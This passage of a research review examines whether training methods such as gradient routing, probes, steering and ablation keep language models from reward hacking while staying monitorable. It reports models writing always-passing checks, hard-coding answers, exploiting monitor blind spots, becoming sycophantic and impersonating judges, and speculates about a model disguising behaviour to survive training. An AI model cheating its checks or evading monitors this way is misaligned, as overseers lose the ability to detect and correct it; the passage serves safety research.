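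An old probe can still work after a concept's direction changes. When a frozen reader supplied the reward, the harmfulness direction in Mistral turned by about 50 degrees, yet the original probe worked almost as well as before. A probe needs to separate examples with the concept from examples without it, and it can still do so after the line between the two groups' averages has turned. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a similar result for probes moved from one language model to another trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. An auditor should measure the probe's accuracy instead of inferring it from the angle.

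These results are good news for auditors who fit a new probe, but the original monitor can still miss misbehavior until they do. Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times a month, and its monitor used to catch 95 cases but catches only 20 after further training. If a new probe catches 95, the information was still in the activations, but the developer missed 80 cases a month in the meantime. The developer may also have mistaken the fall in alarms for an improvement and seen less reason to fit a new probe. Keeping transcripts would at least let the developer run the new probe on the old cases.

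Fitting the new probe also requires labelled examples, and the published tests used examples whose labels the researchers already knew. For Countdown, Fel and colleagues ran transcripts written by the original model through the trained model. If a probe succeeds on those transcripts, the trained model still represents the original model's kind of cheating in a form the probe can read, but the probe might still miss a new kind of cheating that the trained model had learned to write.

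The honesty results in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* show how much a probe's measured accuracy depends on the test examples. New linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.99 on held-out examples from the dataset that supplied their training labels, but only 0.69 to 0.72 on MASK, the benchmark the researchers used to measure honesty. A probe on the original model scored 0.73 on MASK, so the concept was not very readable on those prompts even before training, and training barely changed that.

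A new probe may also detect something slightly different from the behaviour the developer cares about. When a model trained by Libon and colleagues turned a request about bombs into a recipe, a newly fitted harmfulness probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The probe could still find a representation connected with harm, but a high score on that word didn't mean the answer was harmful.

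## Does structural supervision hold up with imperfect labels and larger models?

Gradient routing should keep a network from rebuilding a deleted concept, because the trainer waits until training ends to delete the part that learned the behaviour. Experiments by Cloud and colleagues in 2024 supported this idea in models with up to 0.7 billion parameters. Later work has tried gradient routing with worse labels and on larger models.

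Some of that work trains on a fixed body of text, which is a good way to measure how well routing works when labels are missing. But it can't show whether a model learns to exploit the labels, because the text doesn't change in response to them. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so it can drift towards whatever the supervisor misses.

### Missing labels in a fixed dataset

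Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version of gradient routing called Selective Gradient Masking for language models trained from scratch. In every layer they reserved a small part of the network for the knowledge they wanted to remove. This was one of 32 attention heads, the units that pass information between words, and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 hidden neurons. The label on each example determined how the network trained on it:

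| Label | What runs | Which weights update |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted topic | The whole network | Only the reserved part |
| Confidently some other topic | Everything except the reserved part | Everything except the reserved part |
| Uncertain or missing | The whole network | All of them |

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. The method blocks updates to individual weights but leaves the error signal intact, as *Selective modularity* recommended. The difference was large. In one comparison, a model trained with the 2024 masks ended training with losses that a filtered model had reached a fifth of the way through.

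Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the model's knowledge of Spanish. To simulate labelling errors, they hid the labels of 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. That is about 0.7% of the unlabelled tokens, a ratio they call leakage. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters.

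This was an easy case, because Spanish and English share few words and the researchers chose the missing labels at random. They also varied how many English stories were mislabelled as Spanish. When the labels covered only some of the Spanish stories, masking removed more Spanish than filtering did at most error rates, especially when the labels covered between 40% and 80% of those stories. However, the masked model usually predicted English less well.

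In a second test, the labels had naturally occurring errors. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. Each label covers a whole article, so articles labelled as medicine or other subjects still contain plenty of biology. Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than filtering did. On general knowledge, the masked model matched an ordinary model trained with 5% less computing power. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, it matched one trained with 38% less. The equivalent reduction on those subjects was 7% for a filter that discarded only biology articles and 67% for one that also discarded articles on those subjects.

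The researchers then tried to teach the models biology again. The masked model and the strictly filtered model each needed 350 steps of further training to match a model that had never lost its biology knowledge. A model treated with RMU, a conventional method for removing knowledge after training, needed only 50. Some of this resistance to relearning may reflect general damage. When Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with filtered models of equal general ability, it relearned biology about as fast as the one filtered to remove only biology articles. The masked model also recovered faster at first, so masking may have removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

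Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, scaled up the approach, with a separate removable module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They measured performance on a removed subject by how much of an ordinary model's training it would take to reach the same loss. When half the labels were missing, a routed model with 800 million parameters performed on the removed subjects like an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. Routing clearly helped, but 60% is still far from ignorance, partly because general language skill accounts for much of the performance on any subject.

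Roland and colleagues found that, with complete labels, routing gave results close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and both methods removed the unwanted subjects more thoroughly in larger models. However, they trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters, and they tested missing labels only at 800 million. The improvement with size has therefore been shown only with complete labels, which routing is supposed to make less necessary.

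### When the model writes its own training data

Ward and colleagues tested routing in reinforcement learning, using a method called GRAFT. They attach two small sets of new neurons, called adapters, to a frozen language model, and delete one of them after training. Attempts that a monitor flags update only this removable adapter, and all other attempts update both. At the same time, they train the model on a separate task that has no loopholes, with the removable adapter switched off.

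In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B played a version of Countdown in which it returned both its solution and the function that checks the solution. It could cheat by writing a check that always passes, by dropping the rule against reusing numbers, or by swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor caught every instance of the first cheat and none of the other two. A model can learn to exploit a consistent blind spot like this one, unlike the random errors that Wong and colleagues simulated.

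| Training | Share of answers that cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| Penalty on flagged answers | about 26% |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | about 22% |
| Two adapters with routing, removable one deleted | 1.6% |

The penalty stopped the model from writing checks that always pass, but the model dropped the rule about reusing numbers instead. The routed model wrote checks that always pass in up to 38% of its answers while both adapters were active, and deleting one adapter removed nearly all of the cheating. On a version of the game without loopholes, the routed model's solve rate was roughly 16 percentage points higher than before training.

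The removable adapter had learned to cheat in more than one way. The separate task without loopholes used LeetCode programming problems. On a version of these problems that did allow cheating, the model cheated in about 40% of its answers with the adapter and 10% without it, compared with 11.5% for the original model. Most of this cheating was hard-coding the expected answers, which is impossible in Countdown. But the adapter barely affected cheating in four of five further tests with prompts less like those used in training.

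Ward and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate recorded coding sessions, half of which contained cheating. They labelled only a fifth of the cheating sessions. When prompted to look for cheats, the trained model cheated on none of the 99 tasks, while an untrained model and one trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on roughly 30%. With ordinary prompts, cheating rates were below 5% for most methods, so the experiment couldn't distinguish between them. Each result comes from a single run. Because the sessions were a fixed dataset, the experiment also didn't test whether the largest model in this work would exploit the monitor.

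### Equal rewards are not enough

The argument for gradient routing assumes that a label changes where the network learns but not what training rewards. Ward and colleagues found that equal rewards aren't quite enough to stop the model from learning to evade the monitor. In the toy network with modules A and B, an unlabelled example of the bad action updates both modules, so training strengthens the unlabelled form of the action twice as fast as the form labelled "bad". In reinforcement learning, the faster-growing form also appears more often in the next batch, so the model drifts towards cheating that the monitor misses.

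Ward and colleagues write that masking alone would thus let the monitor "act indirectly as a reward signal". To compensate, they double the removable adapter's update on flagged attempts. They also had to change the optimiser, the program that turns gradients into weight updates, because the original one rescales updates by their usual size and would have cancelled the doubling.

Another distortion arises because GRPO compares each attempt with its group's average. Suppose a group contains two flagged cheats and an honest success that each earn 1, and an honest failure that earns 0. The average is 0.75, so the honest success gets +0.25 and the failure gets −0.75. Only these two attempts train the adapter that the developer will keep, and because their sum is negative, the adapter on balance learns to make its attempts less likely. Ward and colleagues therefore calculate the average from unflagged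 attempts only, which gives the success +0.5 and the failure −0.5.

Their six smaller experiments, on a model with 135 million parameters, test the argument less directly because in a fifth of the training samples, the kept adapter worked alone and the trainers did penalise flagged answers. In another version, they replaced those samples with prompts that had no loophole. The routed models still didn't cheat after deletion, even with 16 ordinary samples for every sample without a loophole. Penalties failed to eliminate cheating in five of the six tasks, even when half the samples had no loophole. These results support the claim that routing doesn't teach a model to exploit its monitor, although the samples without loopholes may explain the routed models' progress on the intended tasks.

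### Routing with a steering vector

All of these methods need labels, which may not exist for kinds of cheating nobody has seen before. One independent experimenter tried to replace the labels with a steering vector, which was a concept direction taken from pairs of synthetic cheating and honest solutions. The experiment used Qwen3-4B on the coding benchmark where the model can overwrite its own tests.

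The vector was too imprecise for choosing which examples to route. On a measure of classification accuracy where 1 is perfect, the best vector made without labels scored 0.45, and one fitted to the true labels scored 0.69. The experimenter then used the synthetic pairs to choose the adapters' starting weights, so that one adapter would learn cheating more readily. Deleting that adapter after training cut cheating from 52.9% to 19.5%.

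That figure probably overstates the vector's contribution. In a control run with the vector reversed, the final model cheated in about 22% of its answers, so much of the reduction may come from deleting any adapter. Routing with reliable labels has worked much better, though on other tasks.

### Changing activations or gradients

Two other methods also leave the reward unchanged. Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) ablates a concept during training, and preventative steering (Chen et al., 2025) steers the model towards it.

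Ablation and steering have opposite effects on what the network still needs to learn. Suppose fitting the training data requires a habit of strength 1, and the model starts at 0. Ablation blocks one way of producing the habit but leaves an error of 1, so training still rewards any other way of producing it. If steering supplies 0.9 of the habit, the remaining error is 0.1, and the weights learn at most that much. If steering supplies 1.5, it overshoots, so the weights learn to suppress the habit by 0.5, and this suppression remains after the steering stops.

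A network can get around ablation only if the layers before the deletion are still learning. When Fel and colleagues froze those layers in their bird classifier, ablation worked nearly as well as training on balanced data, because the earlier layers could not learn to encode the background along a new direction. They found the same in a classifier for collapsed lungs. Freezing most of a language model would also keep it from getting around the ablation, but would limit what it can learn.

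The 2026 conference paper *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* found that the direction of the weight updates changed much more in runs that ended in reward hacking than in clean runs. Its method, trusted-direction projection, keeps each gradient within a set of directions taken from a clean reference, and this delayed reward hacking. Goodfire had tried to keep out pirate speech by deleting one direction from the gradient, but this failed because the network could use all the others. Allowing only a few directions gives the network far fewer ways to learn to cheat. But cheating is still rewarded, so a delay is roughly what one would expect.

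| Method | Does training still reward the behaviour? | How the final model could still learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept ablation | Yes | Earlier layers encode the concept along another direction |
| Trusted-direction projection | Yes | Through updates within the allowed directions |
| Preventative steering | Very little, if the direction and strength are right | Through forms of the behaviour that the direction doesn't cover |
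| Gradient routing | Yes, but mostly in a part the developer deletes | From examples the supervisor didn't flag |

The ways around gradient routing and preventative steering depend on gaps in the supervisor's knowledge, whereas the other two methods can fail even when the supervisor has identified the concept correctly.

### Whether the objective is really unchanged

*Anatomy of Post-Training* challenges the distinction between methods that change the objective and methods that don't. It treats steering, ablation, inoculation prompts, data filtering and penalties as versions of one operation. When a trainer maximises a reward $r$ with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible policy is

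$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. The exponential is the factor by which the reward multiplies the probability of each answer.

Suppose the original model is four times as likely to give a plain answer as a flattering one, and the reward accidentally multiplies the odds of flattery by 4. Training then makes the two answers equally likely. A penalty can cancel the factor of 4, which keeps the odds at four to one in favor of the plain answer. Steering can instead supply the factor of 4 during training, so the weights don't need to change, and the odds return to four to one when the steering stops. Both methods change which final model is optimal, although steering does not change the reward formula.

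This is a good reason not to rely on the phrase "unchanged objective", but it doesn't show that steering encourages evasion as a penalty does. A penalty depends on each answer's score, so the model gains if its flattery scores lower. Steering adds the same direction whatever the model writes, so no answer gets a higher reward by looking less flattering. This is an inference from the two formulas, but it suggests that a better test is whether an answer's reward depends on how the supervisor scores it.

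### A trait that individual examples don't show

Fel and colleagues compared several of these methods on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily. They trained OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, with DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. To measure sycophancy, they asked the model factual questions, told it its answers were wrong, and counted how often it changed them.

Ordinary training made OLMo much more sycophantic, although a language-model judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training examples, and more often in the rejected answers than in the preferred ones. The likely cause is that most of the preferred answers came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, which is less than a tenth as sycophantic. OLMo apparently learned the general difference between the two models.

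| Method | Does it change the objective? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Yes, on a strict definition | No better than a lower learning rate |
| Reward shaping | Yes | No better than a lower learning rate |
| Inoculation prompting | No | No better than a lower learning rate |
| Preventative steering | No | Moderately good |
| Attribution penalty | Yes | Sycophancy stayed near its starting level, with most of the capability gains |

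The successful penalty multiplies amount by influence, as in the bird experiments, and is applied to the model's preference between the two answers. It adds a term to the loss, so it changes the objective. It also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, and a newly fitted probe could still detect sycophancy perfectly. Some other ways of measuring influence failed, so the result supports this particular penalty more than penalties of this kind in general.

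Fel and colleagues suspect that filtering, reward shaping and inoculation prompting failed because these methods need some sign of the behaviour in the data. Gradient routing probably has the same weakness, though they didn't test it. If a supervisor can flag fewer than 1% of the examples, the removable part of the network has almost nothing to learn from. Routing works even when a supervisor misses many bad examples, but it may not help when no single example is bad.

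### Lost performance and entangled skills

Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when an unwanted capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, no method may be able to remove one and keep the other. The 38% loss on subjects close to biology is an example of the useful capability that can be lost. Ward and colleagues report that routed models often do worse on the intended task than penalised ones, partly because unflagged attempts update both adapters. Useful skills can then end up in the removable adapter and be lost when it is removed.

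Routing can also leave the model with no good behaviour to learn from. In one task, Ward and colleagues asked a small model to sort lists of numbers, but on some prompts it could earn reward by copying the list unsorted. The model couldn't easily tell which prompts allowed this, so it copied every list. Routing doesn't change the reward, and because none of the model's attempts were sorted, it never learned to sort. Penalties did slightly better because they made sorting worthwhile on more prompts.

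Their main remedy is to train the kept adapter alone on tasks without loopholes. This training made no significant difference in Countdown, but in two of the six smaller experiments, performance on the intended task fell to almost zero without it. Developers may struggle to find tasks they know are free of loopholes. Ward and colleagues suggest using easier tasks that people can check.

### Behaviour that the labels miss

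Undetected cheating updates both the kept adapter and the removable one, so routing needs some way to stop the cheating from building up in the kept adapter. Ward and colleagues suggest three ways this could happen. First, a model that already earns full reward through detected cheating gains nothing by finding another method. Second, the removable adapter may already make undetected cheating likely, which leaves less to learn from each example. Third, the removable adapter may absorb most of each update.

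The evidence on absorption is mixed. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text updated the reserved weights much more strongly than English text did, but both languages updated the rest of the network by similar amounts. Ward and colleagues saw no strong separation of this kind in exploratory tests.

In Countdown, the explanation is probably that the model had no need to look further, because undetected cheating never became common during training. This is reassuring only if the monitor detects the kind of cheating that the model finds first. Ward and colleagues tuned their smaller experiments to meet this condition. In one, the model answered addition problems and earned extra reward for words such as "indeed" and "actually". The monitor detected "indeed", which appeared in about four-fifths of the cheating answers before training. When the researchers made the monitor detect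 the other words instead, the routed model cheated about 60% of the time.

Random misses did much less harm. When Ward and colleagues had the monitor flag only a tenth of the cheating it could recognise, routing often still cut cheating substantially. A developer may therefore be better off with a monitor that catches a small share of every common form of cheating than with one that catches every instance of a single form.

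### Models that influence their own labels

Routing doesn't reward a model for being mislabelled, but the label still affects which behaviours remain, because anything the monitor flags goes mainly into a part that the developer will delete. A model could therefore preserve a behaviour by making it look innocent during training, so that the kept part learns it too. This is an inference that none of these experiments tested. It requires a model that understands how its training works and has goals for how it will behave afterwards.

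Ward and colleagues used simple rules as monitors in reinforcement learning, and a model can't change a rule's verdict by persuasion. Language-model judges are a more plausible choice for real training. Ward and colleagues note that models trained against such judges have learned to fool them by impersonating the judge, which earned those models reward. A routed model would gain no reward for fooling its judge, so its motive would have to come from earlier training or some other source. Routing removes one cause of deception, but it offers little protection against a model that is already trying to deceive its developers.

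### Retraining until the checks pass

Developers rarely keep the first model they train. Fel and colleagues warn that adjusting rewards or settings after seeing a model cheat puts indirect pressure on monitoring. Ward and colleagues illustrate the danger with a developer who can see only the task reward and the cheating that the monitor detects. Among the models trained without GRAFT, this developer would pick a penalised one that looked clean but cheated on 28% of its attempts. Ward and colleagues also used visible reward and detected cheating to tune the learning rate for their routed models, so their results include a mild form of this selection.

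The pressure can return when a developer chooses training settings by their pass rate. Suppose, hypothetically, that under one group of settings 45% of routed models are honest, 5% cheat in ways the final check misses, and 50% fail the check. If the developer repeats the training with these settings until a model passes, the chance that it cheats is 5 in 50, or 10%, however many attempts that takes. Suppose that under other settings 45% are honest, 40% cheat undetected, and 15% fail. A developer who prefers a higher pass rate will choose these settings, and 47% of the models that pass will be cheating.

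The routing works as intended in both cases, because no reward or gradient depends on the check. The developer's choice of settings causes the selection, so the remedy is again to hold back some checks with different blind spots.
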